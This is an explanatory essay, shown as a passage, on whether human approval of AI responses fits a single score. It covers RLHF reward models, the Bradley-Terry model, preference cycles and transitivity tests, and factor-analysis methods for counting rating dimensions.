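# Is human approval of AI responses really one-dimensional?

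## What would it mean for approval to have one dimension?

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on human approval. People compare a language model's responses and judge which they like better, and the developers then adjust the model to write more of what people liked. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its standard form, it relies on the assumption that one number can express how much a person approves of a response. Yet developers want their assistants to be helpful, harmless and honest, and a response can do well on one of these and badly on another. Whether one number leaves something out depends on what "one dimension" means, and the different senses of the phrase require different evidence.

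### From a choice to a score

The basic data are pairwise comparisons, judgments of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on training language models, gives the example of two models asked for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote rhyming couplets about a fish who finds wonders in a small bowl, and the other wrote a looser poem that plays on the fish's three-second memory. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, so a reader picks the one they prefer. The choice is relative even when a right answer exists. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative, and that both may be wrong. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is. The early work on Claude used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better",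 but the developers reduced each answer to a winner and a loser before training on it.

The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. It has a long history in sport, where the things under comparison are players or teams. For two responses A and B it reads:

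P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

P(A beats B) is the chance that a person prefers A. r_A and r_B are the responses' latent scores, which we infer from people's choices because we can't observe them directly. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns the gap between two scores into a probability, and e is a constant, about 2.718. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A leads by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by 2, the chance is 88%.

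The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so the scores have no natural zero, and adding 100 to both changes no prediction. People compare an AI response only with other responses to the same prompt, so, as Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence*, one can add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any probability. If a poem scores 7 and a piece of tax advice scores 3, that doesn't mean people liked the poem more.

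A language model can produce a new response every time, so developers need scores for responses that no person has judged. They get these from a reward model, a neural network trained to predict human preferences. To build one, they take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response, and train it on many pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Lambert explains that for each pair, training reduces −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is a response's score and σ is the logistic function. This penalty is about 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Once the network ranks most pairs correctly, developers use its output as the reward in training the assistant. Zhao cautions that the formula is a tractable approximation and that using it doesn't commit anyone to the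 view that human values are literally scalar.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

The three attributes come from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. A helpful assistant tries to do what is in people's best interests, an honest one tries to give them accurate information and not deceive them, and a harmless one tries not to harm them. The researchers chose these words because they are simple and memorable and seemed to cover most of what people want from an assistant.

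Askell and colleagues treated helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as overlapping criteria rather than independent axes. If being harmed is never in a person's interest, and failing to do what is in someone's interest always counts as harm, then helpfulness and harmlessness are the same condition. Honesty, on their account, follows from the other two, since people value it either for itself or for what it brings them. They kept the three separate for practical reasons, and considered a fourth, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to correction. The number three therefore reflects which failures they found useful to watch for, not a measurement of how many dimensions people's judgments have.

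*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) collected crowdworkers' judgments of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in two tasks. In one, some workers chose the more helpful and honest of two responses, so honesty was not compared separately. In the other, which dealt with harmlessness, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour. The researchers mostly let the workers interpret the terms as they saw fit.

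### Four claims under one phrase

Someone who holds that approval has one dimension may have any of these in mind:

- One score per person. For a given person and prompt, each response has a single latent score, and the person's choices follow from the gaps between scores.
- One score for everybody. The same scores predict the choices of all people, apart from random error.
- One factor behind the ratings. When people rate helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty separately, the ratings rise and fall together closely enough for one latent variable to account for them.
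- One number for training. A developer loses nothing that matters by training an assistant on a single reward.

A person who weighs several things can still have one score. Suppose someone cares about helpfulness with a weight of 0.6 and harmlessness with a weight of 0.4. Response A rates 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness; response B rates 2 and 3. The totals are:

A: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2

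B: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4

B leads by 0.2, and σ(0.2) is about 0.55, so this person chooses B about 55% of the time. A change in either attribute would shift the odds, but only by changing the total, and the Bradley-Terry model describes this person perfectly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives the general form of this sum, in which the reward ideally approximates a list of ratings, one for each dimension, multiplied by a list of weights. This person's weight vector is (0.6, 0.4).

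So a single score can fit a person's choices very well even if that person cares about more than one thing. A more common mistake is to conclude that no single score can fit because a person cares about several things. Lambert notes that RLHF relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that one utility function can represent preferences that obey a few axioms, such as completeness and transitivity. He then lists ways in which real preferences break these conditions: they drift, they depend on framing, they can be intransitive, and they are multidimensional. But multidimensional preferences need not break the conditions, since the person in the example has two-dimensional preferences and violates none of the axioms. To show that one score per person is not enough, a critic needs choices that no set of total scores could produce, such as a cycle in which a person tends to choose A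 over B, B over C, and C over A.

The single score loses the reason for the rater's choice. Zhao imagines two answers to a medical prompt, one cautious and open about uncertainty, the other shorter but missing a critical caveat. A rater prefers the cautious one. Nobody can tell from that label how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or which of two longer answers they would pick.

Weights can also change with the prompt. For a question about drug doses, the same person might give harmlessness a weight of 0.7, which would put B ahead by 1.1 and raise its chance of being chosen to 75%. For a limerick request, they might give it 0.1, and B's chance would fall to 33%. One score per person still works here, because people compare responses to the same prompt and each prompt can have its own set of totals. A reward model takes the prompt as an input, so it can learn the shift, though whether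 it does so better with several outputs is a separate, empirical question. One score would no longer be enough if the weights changed with the pair being compared, because A's total would then depend on the other response.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, built a full-size version of this example from 128,317 comparisons on Arena, a public website where visitors choose between the responses of two anonymous models. In their model, the value of a response depends on its judged accuracy, on thirteen features of style such as length, tables and emoji, and on the model that wrote it. The weights vary with the prompt and the user. For a given user and prompt, the chance of choosing A over B (when the user does not reject both) is the logistic function of the difference between their values. This shows that a single score can reflect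 many different considerations. It is weak evidence that people really have such a score, because Fradkin and colleagues assumed the logistic form at the outset, and because each prompt on Arena receives only one vote, so their data could never show a cycle among three responses to one prompt.

### One person, many people

A second person weights helpfulness at 0.9 and harmlessness at 0.1. They give A a total of 2.8 and B a total of 2.1, so they have a 33% chance of choosing B. Each person still has a single score for each response, but the two people's scores differ. If a developer pools equal numbers of their choices, B wins 44% of the time, and the fitted score puts A ahead by about 0.24. But the first person prefers B, and the second prefers A by a much larger margin of 0.7.

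Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard practice treats such disagreement as noise around a common truth. When the disagreement is real, fitting a reward model amounts to holding a vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data and a freely adjustable score for every response, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count. Here, that is the average chance that a response wins against the other candidates. The researchers imagine a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' choices. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. In their example, a person with a slight preference counts as much as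 a person whose education depends on the information.

The same theorem also applies when people don't disagree with each other. In Anthropic's public dataset, workers judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. If the two kinds are pooled, a worker can appear to contradict herself when only her instructions changed. Siththaranjan and colleagues call missing variables, such as the instructions here, "hidden context". Researchers have to rule out mixed raters and mixed instructions before they attribute a poor fit to the structure of individual approval.

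Askell and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2021. Some conflicts between the three attributes arise within one person, as when an honest answer hurts the asker's feelings. Others arise between people, as when one person wants help building a bomb to use on the others. If the attributes reduce to a single condition, the conflicts within a person are only superficial, but those between people remain. On that view, there could be something close to one score per person, but not one score for everybody.

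### Ratings are different data from choices

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people gave overall scores to several models' responses to the same opening prompt, then rated their top response on seven attributes, including factuality, safety and helpfulness. The claim about a common factor concerns the seven attribute ratings. Factor analysis, which looks for latent variables behind a table of ratings, was applied to those ratings and does not by itself explain the overall scores.

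The worked example has one score but not one factor. A is more helpful and B more harmless, so the ratings move in opposite directions, but the totals still order the responses. The reverse can also happen. Even if everybody's attribute ratings rose and fell in perfect step, two people might still disagree about which responses are good, and their choices might also depend on something the questionnaire left out. Chen and colleagues found signs of the second possibility. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey never mentioned, were at least as strongly associated with the overall scores as text measures designed to match the seven attributes. This may be partly because the text measures are crude. People who gave an attribute high priority favoured responses from models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but they did not favour responses that scored higher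 on the corresponding text measure.

### Enough for what?

Single-number rewards remain the norm in training language models, according to *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), which explores an alternative. The general principle in their favour is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which says that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of one numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) shows that, under four assumptions about what the hypothesis means, it holds if and only if the preferences in question satisfy five axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that no such reward can express a goal whose parts are incomparable or incommensurable. In defence of single rewards, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton say that one reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives.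 *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes this argument and contests their preference for single-reward methods as the general solution.

The defenders are right about the arithmetic, as the totals of 2.2 and 2.4 illustrate. But a response C that rates 4 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness also totals 2.4, so the person in the example is indifferent between B and C. A developer who wants to rule out every response with a harmlessness of 0 cannot do it with this person's score, however accurate it is. The developer could subtract 10 points from any such response and train on the result. One number would then be enough for training, but it would no longer measure that person's approval. Likewise, a company whose users disagree can choose one set of weights and train on the total without assuming that the users share those weights.

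Training also magnifies small errors. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, the trained assistant produces each response with a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training favours higher rewards. With β at 10, B's lead of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the assistant producing B rather than A by about 7.4. A gap that moved one person's choices from 50% to 55% can thus become a strong tendency in the assistant. So can an error of the same size, even though it would hardly show in a test of how well the score predicts choices.

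## What patterns of choice would a single score rule out?

The Bradley-Terry model rules out cycles and many patterns without cycles. In the model, how often A beats B and how often B beats C together determine how often A beats C.

### Log-odds must add up

The odds of A beating B are the chance that A wins divided by the chance that it loses. If A wins 70% of the time, the odds are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) are about 0.847. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A beating B are simply r_A − r_B, the gap between the two latent scores. Gaps add up:

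(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) = r_A − r_C

If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, each win rate has log-odds of about 0.847. The log-odds of A beating C must be the sum, about 1.69, which means A beats C 84.5% of the time. A rate of 75% or 95% would contradict the model.

Under the same rule, the log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A sum to zero. A Bradley-Terry chooser who judges each pair once can therefore produce a cycle by chance, but the two possible cycles (A over B over C over A, and the reverse) are equally likely. With the rates above, each has a 7.6% chance, so cycles occur fairly often.

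Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, for any number of responses, the model fits if and only if one can give every response a positive number such that the odds for each compared pair equal the ratio of the two numbers. The number for a response is e raised to the power of its score. The condition applies only to pairs that somebody compared.

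### A test that doesn't depend on the curve

The figure of 84.5% comes from the logistic curve. The normal curve, used in Thurstone's older model of comparisons, gives 85.3%. A small failure of the triangle rule might therefore mean that we have the wrong curve, not that describing people's choices takes more than one score.

A weaker rule covers every model in which the chance of choosing A over B rises with the gap between their scores, whatever the shape of the curve. If A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then the gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the smaller gaps. A must then beat C at least as often as the larger of the other two rates. This is strong stochastic transitivity. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, set out two looser versions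 alongside it. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 65% of the time, the conditions require the following:

| Condition | How often A must beat C |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | exactly 88.1% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 80% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 65% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% |

Weak stochastic transitivity is what it takes for the choices to agree with some overall ranking, possibly with ties. A cycle breaks it.

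Someone with a perfectly stable ranking can still break the strong rule. Suppose B is a good answer, A is the same answer with a typo corrected, and C is a very different answer of about the same quality. A reader might choose A over B 95% of the time, because the improvement is obvious when the two are side by side, and B over C 55% of the time. The strong rule then requires the reader to choose A over C at least 95% of the time. But correcting one typo will hardly affect that harder comparison, so 56% is more believable. The ranking is still A, B, C. A violation of the strong rule is therefore evidence against simple one-score models that assume people make errors of the same size on every pair, but it is not by itself evidence of a second dimension.

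### How consistent people produce a cycle

A cycle in pooled data doesn't require anybody to choose in a cycle. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, give the classic example from voting theory. A third of the population ranks the responses A-B-C, a third ranks them B-C-A, and a third ranks them C-A-B:

| Comparison | Groups in favour | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | A-B-C and C-A-B | two-thirds |
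| B over C | A-B-C and B-C-A | two-thirds |
| C over A | B-C-A and C-A-B | two-thirds |

A single score shared by everyone would need r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A, which is impossible. Each person's choices can still fit a score of their own, say 3, 2 and 1 for their first, second and third choices. If a developer fits a Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of these comparisons for each pair, the model gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, when the real split is two to one.

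Such a cycle can't be arbitrarily strong if everybody follows a fixed ranking. At most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" can be true of any one ranking, so the three rates can total at most 200%, which is the total for the three equal groups. If each rate were 75%, the total would be 225%, so some people would have to be choosing inconsistently.

Random error makes the cycle much harder to detect. If each group has Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0 for its first, second and third choices, the two-thirds majorities shrink to about 53%. A rate of 53% would be two standard errors above 50% only with roughly 1,300 judgments of a pair, so most studies would miss the cycle even though the three groups completely disagree about the order of the responses.

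### What the scores leave over

We can arrange the log-odds for many responses in a square table, with a row and a column for each response. Under one score, the entry in row i and column j is r_i − r_j. This equals r_i × 1 + (−1) × r_j, a sum of two products, each multiplying a number for the row by a number for the column. A table's rank is the smallest number of such products needed to build it, so a table built from one score has a rank of at most two.

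A single score cannot give a table of rank one, because the table is skew-symmetric, meaning that the entry for A against B is minus the entry for B against A. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the non-zero eigenvalues of such a table come in pairs, which makes its rank even. The lowest rank it can have is therefore two, unless all its entries are zero.

A rank of two doesn't prove that one score is enough. The majority cycle also has a rank of two, as does every non-zero skew-symmetric table for three responses. A single score also requires one of the two patterns to be constant across responses, like the 1 in the formula above. A rank of four or more would rule out the Bradley-Terry model, but random error gives almost any table of observed rates the highest rank its size allows. So researchers have to ask how much of the table scores can't explain.

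Hodge decomposition splits the table into a part that comes from scores and a cyclic remainder. When every pair has a rate, a response's score is its average log-odds against all the responses, counting zero for itself. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time. The scores of A, B and C are then 0.42, 0 and −0.42, which alone would give rates of 60%, 60% and 70%. The remainder is 0.43 in log-odds for each pair, favouring A over B, B over C, and C over A. In the majority cycle, the scores are all zero, so the whole table is cyclic remainder.

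The total around the triangle, 1.29 in this example, is its curl. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced curl as a measure of inconsistency in rankings. It also warns that if some pairs are missing, every triangle can be consistent while a longer cycle remains, and gives an example with a cycle of six. Okahara and colleagues add the cyclic remainder to the Bradley-Terry model, with a statistical penalty that shrinks it towards zero unless the data support it. They apply the model to dominance contests among animals.

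### Models with room for cycles

Reward models can also make room for cycles. The General Preference Model of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, gives each response an embedding, a list of numbers, in place of one score. In the smallest version, response i has two numbers, a_i and b_i, and the log-odds of i beating j are:

a_i × b_j − b_i × a_j

If b is 1 for every response, this becomes a_i − a_j, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If b varies, we can picture the responses as points around a circle, where each one beats those up to half a turn ahead of it. Three evenly spaced points form a cycle in which each beats the next. Longer embeddings sum the terms from several circles, and with enough circles the model can reproduce any table of log-odds. It still processes each response only once, whereas a network that takes two responses together as input has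 to process every pair.

Two numbers per response can't represent a cycle of three together with a fourth response that beats them all, because the three would have to lie within the same half turn, where they can't form a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. They also show that for embeddings of any fixed length, some cycle is too complex to represent together with a response that beats every member. Their alternative adds an ordinary score to the cyclic part, so a response with a high enough score can beat every member of any cycle.

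Zhang and colleagues tested their General Preference Model on four sets of cyclic choices, which they constructed rather than collected from people. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which responses have AI-generated ratings for several attributes, and switched attributes between pairs, so that A beat B for honesty, B beat C for helpfulness, and C beat A for honesty again. Their model got 100% of the choices right, against 50% to 63% for a Bradley-Terry model. The Bradley-Terry model could not have got them all right, because it ranks the responses and a ranking can agree with at most two of the three pairs in a cycle. The experiment shows that the General Preference Model can represent cycles, but it doesn't show that people produce them.

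Results on more ordinary data are modest. On RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model picks the better response, the General Preference Model raised the average from 74.9% to 82.3% when Zhang and colleagues built it on a small language model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% on a larger one. On the newer RewardBench 2, with the same larger model, Huang and colleagues measured 70.1% for both Bradley-Terry and the General Preference Model, and 71.0% for their hybrid. That 0.9-point gain is weak evidence, because changing details of the hybrid, such as whether to cap the score, moved the average by between −1.0 and +0.6 points. It is also unclear how modeling cycles would produce the gain, since RewardBench 2 tests whether valid answers are ranked above invalid ones, and such an ordering contains no cycles. Huang and colleagues also found signs that the cyclic part of one trained model had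 captured some of the ordinary ranking.

### Do people choose in cycles?

The best-known evidence that individuals can choose in cycles is a 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky. He offered people gambles in which a slightly better chance of winning came with a slightly smaller prize. Some participants chose the larger prize when two gambles had similar chances, but the better chance when the chances were far apart. A series of choices, each for a slightly larger prize, therefore led them to a gamble they liked less than the one they started with.

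A similar rule would produce a cycle among AI responses. Suppose response A rates 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, B rates 2 and 2, and C rates 1 and 3. Someone chooses the more helpful response unless the other is at least 2 points more harmless. They choose A over B and B over C, because harmlessness differs by only 1 point in each pair, but they choose C over A, because C is 2 points more harmless. No fixed weights for the two attributes can reproduce these choices, since the importance of harmlessness depends on which two responses are being compared.

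Okahara and colleagues cite Tversky's study and a 2018 study by Butler and Pogrebna as evidence of intransitive human judgment. But Tversky chose participants who had shown signs of the pattern in a preliminary session, so his results show that it can occur, not that it is common. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter and colleagues reexamined data from his study and more than twenty others, and concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals was lacking. They criticized the statistics, which can mislead in several ways.

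One problem is that people are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want assistants to use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs of AI responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 74% of cases where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. People who pick their favourite 80% of the time would show the same overall agreement of 68%. Even with a fixed ranking of three responses, such a person would produce a cycle 16% of the time when judging each pair once. Choosing at random would produce one 25% of the time.

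A raw count of cycles therefore means little. Okahara and colleagues add that the count doesn't have to rise as choices move further from transitivity. It is better to compare the count with what a suitable model of random error would produce. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for choices between films, using coin tosses and a fitted Bradley-Terry model as baselines. However, its choosers are language models, not people.

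Repeating each comparison many times reduces the noise, but a person's ranking may change between repetitions with their mood or with what they have just read. If someone ranks the responses A-B-C on some days, B-C-A on others, and C-A-B on the rest, their pooled choices form the majority cycle, although they were consistent every day. The 200% limit applies here too, and only choices that exceed it show that the person was inconsistent at a given moment.

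### A test with language models as the choosers

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, September 2026) tests whether one ordering plus noise can explain a set of choices. Seven language models, rather than people, made the choices. The models compared jokes by how funny they were, cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and pedestrians by whom a driverless car should sacrifice. Each task had 50 items, and each model judged every pair repeatedly, in both orders and under four wordings of the question.

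To measure violations, Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by Borda count, or average win rate. For every three items, they calculated how far the top item's win rate over the bottom one fell short of what strong stochastic transitivity requires, counting zero if there was no shortfall, and averaged the results. To estimate how much shortfall noise alone would produce, they fitted a rising curve that converts the gap between two Borda counts into a win rate, without assuming that the curve is logistic. They then used the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of choices and measured the shortfall in each.

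The real shortfall was larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case, even with the wording and order of the options held fixed. The excess was 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, but about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the driverless-car dilemmas. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

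Chawla and colleagues propose that each model's choices mix several consistent orderings, and a mixture of up to five usually predicted unseen pairs as well as or better than a single ordering. But this result has other possible explanations. The baseline only approximates scores, using Borda counts, and errors that differ from pair to pair, as in the typo example, would also make a single ordering predict less well. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish correlated errors from a mixture of orderings. The models also violated transitivity on factual tasks such as ranking cities by population, which has one true order. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in some of its inferred orderings and 41st in the main one, which reflects confusion about Denver rather than a conflict between values.

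The study also fits a mixture to human votes on the driverless-car dilemmas, but reports no transitivity test for people. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collects 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, but tests transitivity only in language models acting as judges, which violated it in 4.7% to 15.3% of cases. A brief search found no transitivity test on people's choices between AI responses, though one may exist.

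### Why common datasets can't refute a single score

Like the Arena votes, most preference data could not reveal cycles even if people produced them constantly. In a typical dataset, each prompt comes with two responses, and, as Xiao and colleagues note, usually no more than one person judges each pair. Scores can always fit such data by giving the chosen response in each pair the higher score. A thousand judges per pair would not help, because if 70% of them chose response A, a score gap of 0.847 would reproduce that rate.

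With n responses to a prompt, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs but only n − 1 independent gaps between scores. The Bradley-Terry model therefore imposes (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 separate conditions on how often people prefer one response to another, which means none for two responses, one for three, and three for four. No conditions link different prompts, because their scores have no common zero.

A reward model does link the prompts, since one network has to score them all. If it predicts new choices poorly, suitable scores may still exist, because the network may not have learned them and because people are inconsistent. If raters pick their own favourite only 80% of the time, even perfect scores would predict no more than 80% of their choices.

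Missing pairs can also hide a large error. Suppose a developer collects comparisons from the three equal groups, but only for A against B and B against C. Both rates are two-thirds, and a Bradley-Terry model reproduces them exactly. It then predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true rate is 33%. If the developer collects all the pairs but no set of scores fits them, Pukdee and colleagues show that training finds the closest approximation, weighting each pair by how often it appears, so the scores depend partly on which comparisons the developer collected.

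Datasets with several responses per prompt are often collected in ways that rule out cycles. Asking people to order the responses or rate each one on a scale forces their answers into a ranking. Much of the material that Jahan and colleagues collected comes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and still has a higher score. Vote totals are single numbers, so preferences derived from them can't form a cycle, whatever the voters thought. When language-model judges do produce cycles, developers may treat them as a fault to remove. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, propose discarding the sets of comparisons with the most cycles before fitting scores.

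A proper test would require the same person to judge every pair among at least three responses to one prompt many times, with enough other material in between that they don't repeat remembered answers. Even 20 judgments per pair would give imprecise results. If the person's true rate of choosing A over C is 84.5%, as the Bradley-Terry model requires, the observed rate would have a standard error of about 8 points. That is precise enough to distinguish 84.5% from 60% but not from 75%, and the 84.5% would itself be an estimate from two other noisy rates.

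## How do psychometricians count the dimensions in a set of ratings?

Separate ratings are much easier to collect than the repeated comparisons that a test for cycles requires. Someone who rates a response for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness produces three numbers, and a few hundred sets of these ratings let a researcher ask whether one latent variable accounts for them. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental traits, have asked such questions since 1904, when Charles Spearman argued that one general ability explains why children who do well in one school subject tend to do well in others. Factor analysis grew out of his work.

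### From correlations to factors

Factor analysis starts from a table of correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two ratings rise and fall in perfect step, and a correlation of 0 means that there is no straight-line relationship between them. Suppose the ratings give this table:

| | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Honesty | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 |
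| Harmlessness | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The simplest model treats each rating as a multiple of one shared latent variable, plus a part that belongs to that rating alone:

rating = loading × factor + unique part

If the ratings and the factor all have a variance of 1, a rating's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between two ratings is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.894 for both helpfulness and honesty and 0.112 for harmlessness reproduce the whole table, since 0.894 × 0.894 = 0.8 and 0.894 × 0.112 = 0.1. The square of a loading is the share of the rating's variance that the factor explains, which is 80% each for helpfulness and honesty but only about 1% for harmlessness.

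With several factors, the correlation between two ratings is the sum of the products of their loadings, one product for each factor. *Exploratory Hierarchical Factor Analysis with an Application to Psychological Measurement* (Qiao, Chen and Ying, 2025) gives the general model as Σ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ. Here Σ is the table of correlations (or covariances), Λ holds the loadings, with a row for each rating and a column for each factor, and Ψ holds the variance of each rating's unique part.

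Researchers usually judge how many factors they need by looking at the table's eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue is the greatest variance that a weighted sum of the ratings can have when the squares of the weights add up to 1. The second is the greatest variance among such sums that are uncorrelated with the first sum, and so on. Each rating contributes a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues for three ratings total 3.

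In the example, the variances of the three weighted sums are about 1.82, 0.98 and 0.20. The first sum weights helpfulness and honesty at 0.70 each and harmlessness at 0.17. The second is almost entirely harmlessness, with a weight of 0.99. The third is the difference between helpfulness and honesty, which varies little because the two nearly duplicate each other.

If every correlation were 0.6 instead, the eigenvalues would be 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The first sum would weight the three ratings equally, and each rating would have a loading of 0.77 in a one-factor model.

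### The same loadings from another angle

Once there are two or more factors, many different sets of loadings fit the correlations equally well. Suppose a questionnaire has several questions about helpfulness and several about harmlessness, and a two-factor analysis gives these loadings:

| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each helpfulness question | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Each harmlessness question | 0.6 | −0.6 |

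Helpfulness and harmlessness are unrelated in this example, although every question loads 0.6 on the first factor. That makes the first factor look like a general one and the second look like a contrast between helpfulness and harmlessness. But if we rotate the two axes by 45 degrees, each helpfulness question loads 0.85 on one factor and 0 on the other, and each harmlessness question does the reverse. Both versions imply correlations of 0.72 within each group of questions and 0 between the groups.

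This turning of the axes is called rotation. Researchers usually look for a rotation in which each question loads strongly on one factor and weakly on the rest. Varimax, a common method, keeps the factors uncorrelated, while oblique methods let them correlate. Rotation can't change how well the model fits, but it can change whether a reader sees a general factor. High loadings on the first unrotated factor are therefore poor evidence of a general factor.

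### Rules for the number of factors

The oldest popular rule, the Kaiser criterion, is to keep one factor for each eigenvalue above 1, because a factor should explain more variance than a single rating does. Both three-rating tables have only one eigenvalue above 1, so the rule gives one factor for each. That is reasonable for the table where every correlation is 0.6, but in the first table it hides that harmlessness is nearly independent of the other two ratings.

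A factor is something that several ratings share, and only one rating here concerns harmlessness. The correlations alone can't show whether that rating measures a second important quality or is mostly noise. A better cutoff wouldn't solve this, but asking more questions would. Suppose the researcher asks three questions about each attribute. The six questions about helpfulness and honesty all correlate 0.8 with one another, as do the three about harmlessness, and the correlations between those two sets are 0.1. The nine eigenvalues are then 5.07, 2.53 and seven of 0.20, which makes the second dimension obvious even though people's opinions of the responses haven't changed.

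In longer questionnaires, the Kaiser criterion tends instead to find too many factors. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* attributes the rule's regular overcounting to chance correlations in a sample, which push some eigenvalues above 1 even when no further factor exists. An alternative is the scree plot, a graph of the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. The researcher looks for the point where a steep fall gives way to a gentle slope and keeps the factors before it, but two people may see the bend in different places.

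Parallel analysis replaces the fixed cutoff with a comparison against random data:

1. Generate many tables of random, unrelated numbers, with as many rows and columns as the real data.
2. Calculate the eigenvalues of each table's correlations.
3. Compare the largest real eigenvalue with the largest random ones, the second with the second, and so on. The threshold is either the average of the random values or their 95th percentile.
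4. Keep factors until a real eigenvalue falls below its threshold.

*Re-evaluation of the psychometric properties of ATE following changes in euthanasia regulations* provides a typical case, with ten questions and 778 respondents. The researchers simulated 1,000 datasets and used the 95th percentile:

| | Real eigenvalue | Threshold | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.139 | 1.229 | Yes |
| Second | 1.179 | 1.163 | Yes |
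| Third | 0.872 | 1.116 | No |

The second factor passes by only 0.016, but a strong first factor makes the threshold harder for a second one to reach. The ten eigenvalues must total 10, so after the first takes 5.139, the other nine average 0.54. In random data, those nine average nearly 1. A real second factor can therefore fall below the threshold, and parallel analysis can then find one dimension in ratings that have two.

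Parallel analysis is nevertheless the best supported of these rules. *Risky Business* reports that studies comparing them have consistently found it better than the Kaiser criterion and the scree plot, though the evidence doesn't clearly favour the 95th percentile over the average. But it would still miss the harmlessness dimension in the three-rating example, because that dimension's eigenvalue is only 0.98 and the second of three random eigenvalues averages about 1.

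### When the rules give different answers

In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people watched or read about an AI system, such as a driverless car or a travel chatbot, and rated how much they agreed with 106 statements about it. Screening left 103 statements and 518 respondents. The Kaiser criterion gave eight factors and parallel analysis gave six. The scree plot gave two, because the eigenvalues fell from 7.58 for the second factor to 2.57 for the third before levelling off.

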